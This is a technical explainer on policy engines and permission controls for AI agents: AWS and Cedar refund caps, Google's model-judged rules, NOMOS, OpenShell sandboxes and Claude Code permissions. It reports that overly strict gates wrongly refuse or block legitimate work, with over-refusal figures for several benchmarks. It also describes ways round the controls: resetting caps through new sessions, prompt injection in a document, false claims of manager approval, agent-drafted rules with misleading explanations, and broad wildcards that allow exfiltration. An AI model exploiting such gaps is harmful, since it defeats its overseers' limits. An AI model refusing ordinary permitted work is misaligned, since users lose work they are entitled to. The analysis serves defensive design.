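The inner part finds every refund request from the past 24 hours with the same order number as the current one. The variable `x` stands for each request's amount, and `k` marks its place in the history, apparently so that two refunds of the same amount count separately. The rule adds up the amounts, including the current request's, and refuses the call if the total is $500 or more. The first $310 request goes through if another rule permits it. The second brings the total to $620, so the engine refuses it.

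Because the rule uses the word `request`, it counts attempted refunds, including refused ones. After the second $310 refund fails, the customer might accept $150, which would bring the total paid to $460. But the rule adds up all three attempts, gets $770, and refuses the $150 too. If the rule used `response` instead, it would count only completed refunds and allow the $150.

Counting only completed payments creates a different problem, because an agent can exceed the cap by sending several payments at once. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent sends three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap. None has finished when the engine checks the others, so a rule that counts responses allows all three, while one that counts requests refuses the third. AgentCore authorises only one request at a time in each session, but the engine can still approve a second payment before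 the first has finished. Counting requests is safer for refunds, even though it wrongly refuses a few customers.

The history covers only one *session*, a group of calls with the same session number. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies that number, and a new session starts a new count. A customer who opens a second chat could therefore get another $499 on the same order. AWS states that a rule can't add up activity across sessions, however it is worded, so a per-customer limit has to be in the payment software or another system that keeps its own totals. The shop's own program should also set the session number, because if the agent could choose it, an attacker who manipulated the agent could reset the cap at will.

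AWS's descriptions conflict on what happens when a call has no session number. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) says the service generates a number and the call starts with an empty history. If a program omitted the number, its cap would then reset on every call. According to the AWS manual, the gateway doesn't generate a number, and such calls fail if the engine contains a temporal rule. Teams should test this before relying on a cap.

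When someone adds or changes a temporal rule, the service ends the sessions that depend on the old rules. The next call in each session returns an error, and the program has to start a new session, which has no history. Suppose a customer has already received $450 on an order when the shop cuts the cap from $500 to $100. The total starts from zero in the new session, so the agent can pay up to $99 more on the same order.

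The proofs described above also don't cover Dogwood's temporal conditions, because Cedar Analysis doesn't support them. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language for this reason. The shop could still prove that its single-refund limit rises only to $750, but not that its 24-hour cap works as intended.

An AWS tutorial sets out seven requirements for an imaginary private bank's trading agent and gives a rule for each, but at least two of the rules don't enforce their requirements. One requirement limits the value of trades in a session to $60,000, but the printed rule adds up a cost field from price look-ups, so trades don't count towards the limit. Another is meant to remove the agent's right to trade after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. The printed rule does the reverse and permits trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact in the past 15 minutes.

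The rules also fail to enforce all their conditions when used together. Several permit the same trading action under different conditions, and a request needs to match only one of them. With all seven rules in force, a $30,000 trade without the required approval would go through if the agent had looked up a price in the past 30 seconds. To require every condition, the author would have to put them all in one `permit` rule or write them as `forbid` rules with exceptions, as AWS does for caps and approvals in its authoring guide. This is sample code for an imaginary bank, but specialists wrote it for publication, and a hurried analyst is unlikely to do better.

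### An outside comparison

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities compared Dogwood and Cedar with their own policy engine for agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report to an outside website but not the company's inventory. The agent copies the inventory into the report file, then uploads the report with the same command that was harmless before the copy.

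A Dogwood rule could look for an earlier copy command. But if the agent copied the inventory through several temporary files, the rule would have to trace each step, and its author would have to decide in advance how many steps to cover. Tether instead gives each file a sensitivity label that every copy inherits. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, observes which files and websites the command uses, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them.

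Tether also supports proofs about whole sequences of actions. Sistla and colleagues classify Cedar's proofs as covering single actions and list none for Dogwood. They wrote their policies in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved seven properties of a 24-rule policy for sequences of any length. One is that if the agent's context starts with no data labelled secret, none ever enters it. The proof depends on Tether correctly identifying what each command did. In early tests, an AI attacker succeeded in 40% of attempts because of gaps in that part of the system, and the rate fell to zero after two rounds of fixes.

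On recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks it could model and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. The 344 exclude attacks that used background processes or databases, or that depended on what a change meant, such as harmful code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. The researchers also refined their policy on recordings from the benchmarks, so it may perform worse on new tasks. They didn't run Dogwood on these tasks, partly because its sandbox supports only a restricted set of commands. They therefore compared it with Tether, their own system, only on features.

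Tether's advantages matter less for the refund agent because the agent's tool calls already state the order and the amount, so there is no need to work out what a command did. Tether also couldn't enforce the $500 cap on an order, because it doesn't yet keep counts or running totals. The researchers mention adding them as a possible extension, along the lines of Dogwood.

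## Plain-language rules, judged by a model or translated into code

With AWS's service, an operations manager can write a rule in English, but the gateway enforces a Cedar translation of it. With Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, a language model interprets the English rule itself each time an agent proposes a tool call. Legal, compliance and operations staff can use either method without programming, but only the translated rule has a fixed meaning that people can inspect before it goes live.

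### Google's two checks

When the agent's model produces a tool call, Google's gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the agent. The gateway looks up the agent's rules and sends them to the policy engine, along with the proposed call, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. According to Google Cloud, a model in the engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message and a reason that the agent can pass on.

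One of Google's sample rules accepts refunds only up to $80. Having a model check that limit takes a lot of computation just to compare two numbers. Google's sample log entry for one refund check lists 1,859 tokens.

The judge is more useful when a rule depends on the meaning of a text. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent, which can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only rule is that quarterly results may go only to company email addresses until the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The engine allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor that is copied to a personal Gmail account.

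In the example, the agent also opens a planning document that contains a prompt injection, a hidden instruction to delete some draft files. The rule doesn't mention deletion, but the call to delete the files fails the first check because the user never asked for it. A Cedar rule could check the email addresses, but it couldn't recognise unreleased results in a message unless other software had labelled them first.

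The judge can use only the information it receives. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, advises customers to put facts such as the earnings date in the agent's system instructions. If the company moves that date, somebody has to edit the agent's prompt, not just the rule in the console. Sehrawat also warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a probabilistic model. She recommends reviewing them in a dry run before enforcing a rule, and keeping other controls in place.

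### Editing, testing and logging

In Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, an employee creates a rule by opening a web page, selecting the agent and tools, typing up to 5,000 characters and clicking a button. The listed steps don't include approval by a second person.

Google's dry-run setting applies to the whole connection between the gateway and the engine. If the refund shop turned it on to test one new rule, it would stop enforcing all its other rules on that connection, so the shop should test in a separate environment. AWS's log-only mode avoids this problem because it applies to individual rules. The shop should also repeat its test refunds several times, since the same call may pass once and fail the next time.

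Each log entry contains an overall verdict, plus a verdict and a short rationale for each proposed action. In Google's sample, the judge allowed a refund because it matched the user's request and complied with a rule about the length of order numbers. A compliance officer can read this without knowing code, and may notice if the judge has misinterpreted a rule. But the model also generates the rationale, so the rationale may not reflect what produced the verdict. The sample entry also lacks the rule's text and any version number.

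The engine doesn't evaluate *streamed* responses, which arrive a few words at a time. A developer who turns on streaming to make the agent feel faster could therefore disable the checks without changing any rules.

### Evidence on model judges

Google Cloud's overview of the feature gives no error rates, but the NOMOS paper by Yu and colleagues offers some evidence about other models. To audit the program that counted violations in their experiments, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 tool calls against the same policy clauses. The model and the program disagreed on 77 of the calls.

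The researchers traced 30 of the disagreements to factual errors by the model. For example, it judged bookings made 23 hours earlier to be too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 came from different readings of the policy, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes or only the next one. The program was wrong in three cases, and one remained unresolved. Suspected violations were overrepresented in the sample, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary traffic.

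In a second test, a model judge enforced the airline policy during the simulations. The agent completed 47.2% of tasks correctly, about the same as the 47.6% with NOMOS's fixed rules, but the average simulation took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. When the researchers switched to a judge running on local hardware, the share of tasks completed correctly in all five attempts fell from 38% to 16%. Changing the model behind Google's judge could similarly alter its verdicts, even if no one edits a rule.

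### Translating a medical policy into Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, by researchers at Sondera, tests the translation of plain-language rules into code on MedAgentBench, a set of simulated tasks for agents that read and update medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules and hand-coded enforcement for 23 of them. Sondera ran the same policy through its own system.

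Like AWS's service, the system has a model write candidate Cedar rules and uses ordinary software to reject faulty ones. It adds a second check, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash compares the rules with the English policy. Feedback from both checks goes back to the model that writes the rules, Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers replayed recorded runs and counted those in which the Cedar rules would have blocked something. The agents had used basic web requests, purpose-built tools, or those tools with Hong and colleagues' rules enforced. The adversarial tasks contained prompts meant to provoke violations.

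| Tasks | Agent's set-up | Runs that broke the 23 hand-coded rules | Runs blocked by Cedar | Runs with an attempted write blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Original | Purpose-built tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Original | Tools with hand-coded rules | 0.0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
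| Adversarial | Purpose-built tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Tools with hand-coded rules | 0.0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

The paper attributes the higher block rates to broader coverage of the policy. It says Cedar's rate is consistently higher than the violation rate, but Cedar's rate is lower in both rows for web requests.

The last column is harder to interpret. Cedar blocked 352 of the 358 runs that tried to change a record, which the paper presents as a strength. But the original tasks were ordinary requests, and a policy that refused every write would have blocked all 358. The two prohibitions that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a write, so any recorded run without those steps would fail. The researchers measured policy coverage but not whether agents could still do their work, so the rate of wrongly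 blocked actions is unknown. They warn that overly narrow policies can lead developers to switch protection off.

The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.7 to transcribe technical restrictions from Hong and colleagues' server, so some of the rules didn't come from the policy. Of the 29 prohibitions that blocked at least one call, 14 came from that server.

Four of the policy's eight sections, on matters such as how the agent presents itself and explains its reasoning, have no Cedar rules. The translation also omits privacy rules against helping to re-identify patients and against sharing records for purposes other than care. Because the Cedar policy allows anything it doesn't forbid, the engine doesn't enforce any of the omitted rules, but a privacy officer who read only the English version might assume that it did.

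The confirmation rule relies on other software to determine whether the user has confirmed. It blocks a write only if that software returns "false", so it doesn't block the write if the answer is missing. The researchers list Cedar's lack of memory between calls as a limitation and plan to add conditions on the order of actions.

### NOMOS and rules that cannot work

NOMOS gives the translating model less freedom. A person prepares a list of conditions that the gate can test, such as "the user has confirmed", and writes a short program for each. The model then matches each sentence of the policy to one of these conditions and to the tools it should govern. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the matches that win a majority vote. Ordinary code repairs or removes rules that couldn't work. When the gate blocks a call, it returns the rule's identifier and the original policy sentence.

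The airline policy produced 79 candidate rules, of which 29 had structural defects. One faulty candidate would have required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. After the system merged duplicates, ten rules remained. The retail policy produced 53 candidates, of which seven were defective, and five rules remained. When the researchers turned off all the checks in a separate test, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules couldn't function.

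In the retail simulation, the gate cut violations from 30.8% to 6.9% of record-changing calls, with no significant change in completed tasks. In the airline simulation, completed tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That difference wasn't significant for single attempts, but the improvement was significant when a task had to succeed in two, three or four attempts.

Yu and colleagues checked whether the refusals were justified by comparing them with a separate set of handwritten rules. Those rules also refused all 228 airline calls that the gate would have blocked, and 153 of the 159 retail calls. But the gate and the handwritten rules both wrongly refused cabin upgrades for basic economy passengers, which the airline allows even though it forbids changes to their flights. The researchers found at least four of these false refusals by checking individual cases.

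The rules interfered more with legitimate work in AgentDojo, a benchmark with attackers' instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each type of work. Most of the resulting rules require the user to have named the target of an action, such as the recipient of a message.

| Type of work | Successful attacks without gate | Successful attacks with gate | Ordinary tasks completed without gate | Ordinary tasks completed with gate |
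|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office documents and email | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The gate made the Slack agent nearly useless. To summarize an article that Bob posted, for example, the agent has to open a link it found in a message. The rule can't distinguish Bob's link from an attacker's, so it blocks both. The refund agent would probably remain more useful, because customers usually identify the order themselves.

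Translating the same policy twice can produce different rules. Two translations of the travel policy attached different conditions to the calendar tool, and one allowed an attack that the other would have blocked. So if the legal team edits one sentence and translates the policy again, rules based on unchanged sentences may change too. A reviewer should compare the complete old and new sets of rules.

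Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes only from benchmarks, and that a policy sentence the translator misses goes unenforced without warning. In the airline policy, the system extracted candidate rules from only six of eight sections. The gate also treats structured data from tools as trusted, so an attacker who got an account into a customer's transaction history could make that account an approved recipient. Corners has published the rules and results but not the software, so outsiders can't repeat the translation.

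### When the written policy is wrong

An accurate translation also preserves any mistakes in the original policy. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using tasks whose expected answers contradict the benchmark's written policy. It treats the expected answers as what the organisation really wants. This assumption is convenient, since such contradictions would normally count as errors in the benchmark.

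They found three kinds of gap that make an agent what they call "compliant but wrong" when it follows the policy exactly. In the first, the text is too narrow or vague about its scope. One airline policy covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the expected answers also allow other reasons. In the second, the text omits an exception. A shop allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, so a customer with a broken chair can't get an identical replacement. In the third, the text adds a condition that nobody intended, such as offering compensation for a delayed flight only if the customer also wants to change or cancel the booking.

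The team wrote 30 test tasks around such gaps. Without help, Gemini 3 Pro completed 1% of the new airline tasks, compared with 66% of the original ones. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 30% of the new airline tasks, so the size of the problem depends partly on the model.

With PolicyBank, a developer tests the agent and explains what it should have done. A second model uses the explanation to revise notes on how to apply the policy to each tool, and the agent consults these notes in later tasks. This raised Gemini's score on the airline gaps to 74%. The score was 90% when a person supplied the exact correction and 31% when the developer reported only whether a task had passed or failed.

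The system can also overcorrect when it revises its notes. After learning that insurance should cover more than illness and bad weather, it broadened the rule so much that the agent allowed a voluntary cancellation that didn't qualify. Feedback on that task then led it to narrow the rule, but a live shop could have paid out real money before the correction. Choi and colleagues assume that feedback is trustworthy and leave mistaken or malicious feedback for future work. A shop could treat the revised notes as proposed amendments that the policy's owner must approve before the enforced rules change.

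### "Large refunds need approval"

Suppose a compliance officer at the shop writes the rule "Large refunds need approval". The rule doesn't specify what amount is large, who has to approve, what counts as evidence of approval, or whether two refunds on one order are added together.

The officer can save the sentence unchanged in Google's system. Google Cloud advises against words such as "reasonable" and "expensive" because models handle exact limits better, and "large" has the same problem. But Google's list of configuration errors includes missing rules but not vague ones. The judge returns only *allow* or *deny*, so it can't pause a refund while a manager decides.

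A translator has to fill in the gaps before the rule can run. It might produce this Cedar rule:

```cedar
permit(
    principal,
    action == Action::"IssueRefund",
    resource
) when {
    context.amount < 500 ||
    context.manager_approved
};
```

The original sentence mentions neither $500 nor a manager. The rule would pass software checks because it is valid and has no internal conflict. A model critic might flag the invented number or accept it. The compliance officer could notice both additions before the rule went live, but only if somebody showed her the code or explained it in plain English.

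With no other refund rules in force, the two approaches might treat the same requests like this:

| Request | Model judge | Cedar rule |
|---|---|---|
| $450 without approval | Could go either way | Allow |
| $620 without approval | Probably deny | Deny |
| $620, with the customer claiming that a manager approved it | Might allow | Deny |
| Two refunds of $310 in one conversation | Could go either way | Allow both |

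The third row is a risk in practice. In one of Google's examples, a marketing agent needs a manager's approval to start a campaign. The engine allows the campaign after the user writes that a manager has approved the $50,000 budget, without anyone checking with the manager. That may be acceptable when the user is an employee, but a customer could lie. The Cedar rule avoids this only if `manager_approved` comes from the shop's own approval system and the agent's model can't set it.

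The judge has the advantage in the fourth row. It has the earlier conversation, which the Cedar rule lacks, so it may detect that the customer has split a large refund in two.

In NOMOS, a person would have to define "the refund is large" before the translation, so the program for that condition would contain the dollar limit. If no such condition existed, the model might match "need approval" to "the user has confirmed", and the customer could approve the refund by typing "yes". The structural checks wouldn't catch this mistake. But if the five translation attempts disagreed, the vote could reject some or all of the readings. The system lists rejected rules in a report, where an engineer might notice that the sentence was unclear.

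With Google's judge, the ambiguity appears only in the verdicts. A customer might complain about a refusal, or an employee reading the log might notice that the judge allowed one $450 refund and denied another. A dry run could reveal the ambiguity earlier if somebody compared the verdicts on similar cases.

If an auditor later investigates the $620 dishwasher refund, they can run the logged request through the saved version of the Cedar rule and get the same answer. Translating the original sentence again may produce a different rule, so the shop should also keep that sentence, the name of the model that translated it, and a record of who accepted the $500 limit.

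If a model judged the refund, the auditor can read its original rationale. To repeat the test, the auditor would need the rule's old text, the conversation, the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the same version of the model, and the verdict might still differ. If 20 repeats produced 14 approvals and six refusals, the auditor would know that the rule was too vague, but not whether the shop had meant to allow the refund.

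## Permissions changed while an agent works in OpenShell and coding tools

A customer-service agent makes the same few kinds of tool call, so the shop can write most of its rules in advance. A coding agent is harder to plan for because the commands it runs and the websites it needs depend on what it finds. An agent fixing a bug in the refund software may find halfway through that it needs to reach a site nobody anticipated. The developer then has to stop the work or change the agent's permissions while it runs.

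OpenShell, an open-source system from NVIDIA, runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. A single YAML policy governs each sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, OpenShell locks some sections of the policy when it creates the sandbox, but a developer can replace others while the agent works.

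### Locked and reloadable sections

| Section | What it controls | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| `filesystem_policy` | Which folders the agent can read or write | No |
| `landlock` | What happens if the system can't enforce the folder rules | No |
| `process` | Which user account the agent runs under | No |
| `network_policies` | Which programs can connect to which addresses | Yes |
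| `network_middlewares` | Extra processing of permitted traffic, such as removing passwords | Yes |

The split depends on where OpenShell enforces each section. For files, it uses Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel. Just before the agent starts, its process applies a set of file rules to itself, and the kernel blocks any access outside them. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that a process can't remove these rules, only add stricter ones. Every process it starts inherits them. A manipulated agent therefore can't lift its own restrictions, but a developer also can't give a running agent access to another folder.

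Landlock's design would let a process tighten its own rules later, but nobody can rely on a manipulated agent to do that. OpenShell requires a new sandbox for any change to the file section, even one that removes access. The `process` section is also fixed, because OpenShell switches the agent to an unprivileged user account before starting it and blocks the usual ways of regaining privileges.

OpenShell checks network access outside the agent's process. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the agent can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays its traffic. For each ordinary connection, the proxy uses Open Policy Agent, a policy engine, to check whether the program making the connection may reach that address. New rules loaded into the engine apply from the next connection, and the agent keeps running.

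Adding a network rule for a program that can't use a web proxy, such as many database clients, can still require a new sandbox. OpenShell captures these programs' connections with a separate component, which it installs only if the original policy contains at least one such connection. If a developer tries to add the first one later, OpenShell rejects the whole update and keeps the old policy. A team that might need to connect an agent to a database should plan for it when creating the sandbox.

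The kernel may not enforce the file rules even though they are locked. Under the default setting, `best_effort`, a sandbox on a system without Landlock starts with no kernel-level file restrictions and logs a high-severity warning. The alternative, `hard_requirement`, stops the sandbox from starting on such a system. Operators have to choose the setting before the sandbox starts, because it is in a locked section.

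### One rule change, from refusal to retry

Suppose the developer's agent may read from GitHub, where the shop keeps its code, but not write to it. While fixing the first bug, the agent finds another and tries to open an *issue*, an entry in the project's list of problems, with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. Opening an issue takes a POST request, and the policy allows only requests that read, so the proxy returns an error. The sandbox's log records the address, the program and the reason for the refusal.

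The proxy refuses the request only because the existing rule contains `enforcement: enforce`. By default, OpenShell checks the contents of web traffic in `audit` mode, which logs violations but lets the requests through.

To allow the new issue, the developer downloads the current policy and changes the GitHub entry to this:

```yaml
network_policies:
  github:
    name: github
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
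        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: {method: GET, path: "/**"}
          - allow: {method: POST, path: "/repos/acme/shop/issues"}
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/gh
```

Only `gh` may use this entry. It can read anything its GitHub account can access, but it can open issues only in the shop's own project. One of NVIDIA's examples uses the broader path `/repos/*/issues`. An asterisk in OpenShell can match any text, including slashes, so this rule would also let the agent open issues in other people's public projects. A manipulated agent could publish the shop's code in such an issue.

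The developer uploads the edited file with `openshell policy set` to the *gateway*, the component that stores policies and distributes them to sandboxes. The gateway validates the complete file before accepting any of it and stores a valid file as a new revision. The *supervisor*, the program that enforces the policy inside the sandbox, then loads the revision. With `--wait`, the command finishes only when the sandbox reports that it has loaded the revision, or when the check fails or times out.

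The supervisor also closes connections that programs opened under the old rules. Otherwise, a program could keep sending data through an open connection after the developer had withdrawn its permission. Most programs reconnect automatically, and the proxy applies the new rules to the new connection. The agent can then retry its request and open the issue. But closing connections can interrupt a long download, apparently even if the edit concerned a different address.

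If the gateway rejects the file, the old policy stays in force. If an error appears later, when the supervisor tries to load the rules, the supervisor by default blocks all new outgoing connections until it receives a valid policy. This stops the agent's work even if the edit was a small addition, whereas Open Policy Agent's bundle system would keep the old rules. Operators can choose between blocking connections and keeping the old rules for the whole gateway, and an individual sandbox can't override their choice.

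Like a disconnected Open Policy Agent engine, a sandbox that loses contact with the gateway keeps its last valid policy, according to NVIDIA.

Developers can make small edits with `openshell policy update`, which merges a change into the live policy. Merging can grant more access than intended, because each rule lets every listed program reach every listed address. Suppose a rule lets `gh` reach GitHub and a file-sharing site. If a developer added `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, to give it access to GitHub, `curl` would also gain access to the file-sharing site. The gateway rejects the edit unless the developer has listed both addresses for `curl`. To give `curl` access only to GitHub, the developer can use a separate rule.

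The gateway keeps earlier revisions. To undo an edit, a developer can retrieve the old text and upload it again.

### Approving a rule that the agent wrote

Developers can add network rules by approving blocked requests instead of writing the rules themselves. When an agent tries to reach an address that the policy doesn't cover, OpenShell blocks the connection and displays the request in a terminal window. If a developer approves it, OpenShell adds the address to the sandbox's policy as a new revision.

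NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature that lets the agent draft policy rules. After an action is refused, the agent can read the current policy and recent log entries, then submit a proposed rule with an explanation. The proposal has no effect until a developer outside the sandbox approves it. The developer can also reject it with a comment such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only", which the agent can use to write a narrower version.

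The approver has to check the rule itself, because the agent writes the explanation. An agent that has read an attacker's instructions might describe a file-sharing site as a source of documentation. OpenShell also drafts rules itself from blocked connections. If it has no record of the individual web requests, it drafts a rule for the entire connection, with no limit on what the agent may send.

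The sandbox log records the refusal, the proposal, the decision, the loading of the new rules and the successful retry, so an investigator can follow the whole change there without matching a decision log to a pull request. But the process requires only one approver, who may be in a hurry to get the agent working again. Xu and colleagues found that administrators in this position often granted too much access.

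### When live rules and the stored file differ

The refund shop might keep its OpenShell policy in a repository and review each edit, as NVIDIA suggests. A live change doesn't reach that repository unless somebody also commits it. After a few weeks of approvals, a long-running sandbox may have many permissions that no reviewer has seen.

How long these permissions last depends on the product. In OpenShell, an approved address survives a restart but disappears when someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. NVIDIA also offers NemoClaw, which runs the assistant OpenClaw inside OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *Customize the Sandbox Network Policy*, NemoClaw resets live edits when the sandbox stops. It then uses a baseline file and any *presets*, ready-made sets of rules for services such as Slack.

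| How someone made the change | After a restart | In a new sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a blocked address in OpenShell | Still there | Gone |
| Edited NemoClaw's live policy directly | Gone | Gone |
| Added a preset file to NemoClaw's repository and applied it | Still there | Still there |
| Edited NemoClaw's baseline file and ran set-up again | Still there | Still there |

NVIDIA recommends temporary approvals for exploratory work and the policy file for addresses developers need regularly. If an approval ends too soon, the agent is refused again, and someone will probably notice.

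Losing a temporary ban is more dangerous. Suppose the shop learns that attackers have taken over a website its coding agents use, and a developer blocks the site in a running sandbox. That night, another developer recreates the sandbox from the repository's file, which still permits the site. The agent can connect to it again, and no error message appears. An emergency ban should go into the stored file on the same day as the live edit.

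The two versions can also diverge when someone uploads the stored file, because the command `openshell policy set` replaces the live policy. If a developer adds a database's address to NemoClaw's baseline file and uploads that file, the sandbox loses all its presets without warning, and access to Slack might stop working. NemoClaw's `policy-add` command avoids this by merging a preset into the live policy. According to NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability*, a preset normally applies from the next request.

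The shop can find such differences by comparing the live policy with the file in the repository. The *base* policy contains only what people wrote. The *full* policy also includes rules that OpenShell adds for the services whose credentials the agent uses, so it can differ from the file even if nobody has edited the live policy.

An organisation can also prevent live edits to individual sandboxes by setting a global policy, which replaces the policies of all its sandboxes. The gateway then rejects changes to any single sandbox's policy until someone removes the global one. This gives the organisation one set of rules to review, but a developer whose agent needs access to a new website has to wait for someone who controls the global policy to allow it.

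### Permission rules inside Claude Code

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also have their own permission systems, which check tool calls before they run. These systems work with or without a product like OpenShell. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in Anthropic's Claude Code.

A rule in Claude Code names a tool and, if necessary, a pattern. `Read(./.env)` covers reading the `.env` file, which often contains passwords, and `Bash(curl *)` covers any command that starts with `curl`. A rule can allow matching calls, refuse them or make Claude Code ask the user each time. Claude Code also asks about any call that no rule covers.

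| Where the rule is | Who or what it belongs to |
|---|---|
| Managed settings | The organisation's administrator |
| User settings | The individual user |
| Project and local settings | The folder that contains the project |
| Session rules | The current session |

Claude Code combines the rules from all these places and checks `deny` rules first, so a `deny` rule overrides an `allow` rule no matter where each is set. If the shop's administrator forbids reading `.env`, a developer can't get around the ban by adding an `allow` rule to the project's settings.

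As in Cedar, an administrator can impose an urgent restriction by adding one rule, but making exceptions is harder. If that rule bans all `curl` commands and one project needs `curl` to test its website, an `allow` rule for that project won't override the ban, so the administrator has to narrow it.

The shop can commit a project's settings file to its repository and require review of each edit, as with a Rego policy. A user's own settings file is outside the project, so project reviewers won't normally see it.

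### Saving an answer as a rule

When Claude Code asks for permission, the user can approve a single call or choose to stop being asked about calls of that kind. The second choice saves an `allow` rule, either for the current session only or in a settings file that also applies to later sessions.

Suppose the agent asks to run `curl` to check whether the shop's website is working. A one-time approval permits only that check. If the user instead saves the rule `Bash(curl *)`, they have edited the policy, probably while thinking about something else. The agent can later use `curl` to download a program or upload a file without asking, even though the user saw only the harmless check when saving the rule.

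A saved answer takes effect immediately, and no second person reviews it. The settings file stores each rule as a line of text, with no field for its author. If the file is in a repository, the commit history may show who saved the rule, but a user's private settings file may have no such history. To reverse the decision, the user has to remember that the rule exists, find its line and delete it.

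Claude Code also lets plugins and remote services answer prompts on the user's behalf. Fei and colleagues showed that answering a prompt can amount to administering the policy. An organisation can keep some separation between using a permission and granting it by putting its most important bans in the managed settings, which answers to prompts cannot change.

Asking about every call is impractical because a coding agent may work for hours or run unattended. The shop could reduce prompts by having someone review a list of narrow permissions for routine commands, such as running the project's tests. Users could then save further approvals for the current session only.

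### Permissions that never expire

Session rules end with the session, and recreating an OpenShell sandbox clears its live approvals, whether or not the agent still needs the access. A permission can therefore disappear in the middle of a task. Permissions in a settings file may remain for years after the project that required them has ended.

Researchers studying agents have also paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 72, or 17%, dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. The survey found ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them while an agent runs, let them expire, or check afterwards that a permission was still valid when the agent used it. Only 27 works, or 6%, included any mechanism for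 undoing changes.

The researchers ran 15 additional rounds of searches specifically on governance, authority, rollback and related topics. These more than quadrupled the collection, but the share of works on governance rose only from about one-sixth to one-third. The researchers call their counts scoping estimates because the collection isn't exhaustive. It also consists mainly of research papers, so the percentages don't show how many commercial products can revoke permissions or make them expire.

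Ding and colleagues also warn that an agent's memory can act as a permission. An assistant might learn over many purchases that its user likes a fast checkout and stop asking for confirmation before paying. Nobody has saved an `allow` rule, so deleting old rules wouldn't restore the confirmation step.

The survey describes a few designs that limit how long authority lasts. One, by Deochake and colleagues, covers agents that start other agents. The parent must keep signaling that it is still running, and its descendants lose their authority within a fixed time after the signal stops. This prevents a forgotten agent from continuing to act after the operator has shut down its parent.

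Parakhin limits unauthorised actions by number instead of time, which matters because agents work quickly. If a revocation takes 60 seconds to take effect, an agent that makes ten calls a second can make 600 calls in the meantime. A permission valid for only 20 calls would run out after two seconds.

Circumstances can also change between an approval and the action. Zhu and colleagues proposed rechecking the conditions when the action runs and blocking it if they no longer hold. This would stop the $300 refund in the earlier example, which was awaiting approval when the limit dropped. A tool can change too after a user has approved it. Bhatt and colleagues tie each permission to a signed version of the tool's description, so a new description invalidates the old permission.

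Even a used-up permission can become valid again if someone restores an agent from a saved copy of its earlier state. Zheng and colleagues point out that the restored agent may repeat an action in slightly different words, so other systems treat it as a new request. If a manager approved one $620 refund and the shop then restored the agent to a point before the payment, the agent could pay the customer twice. To prevent this, the shop has to keep its record of completed payments and used approvals outside the state it restores.

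## Agent Control and rules edited on a central server

Approving a new address in OpenShell normally changes the rules for one sandbox, but a company with fifty agents may need to change a rule for all of them at once. Agent Control, which the AI evaluation company Galileo released as open source in March 2026, keeps the rules for many agents on one server. An authorised person edits a rule in a web dashboard, and running agents apply the change without being redeployed or restarted.

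### The parts of a control

Agent Control calls each rule a *control*. According to Strands Agents, whose agent framework supports it through a plug-in, a control has four parts. The shop could use them for its $500 limit like this:

| Part | What it sets | Setting for the refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the check runs | Before the refund tool runs |
| Selector | Which data the check inspects | The refund amount |
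| Evaluator | How the check assesses the data | Match amounts of $500 or more |
| Action | What happens on a match | Deny |

How easily someone can edit the limit depends on the evaluator. One built-in evaluator searches for a text pattern. For whole-dollar amounts of $500 or more, the pattern would be `^([5-9]\d\d|\d{4,})$`. Raising the limit to $750 means replacing it with `^(7[5-9]\d|[89]\d\d|\d{4,})$`, which few operations managers could write correctly. Another evaluator checks data against a JSON schema, where the limit can be an ordinary number.

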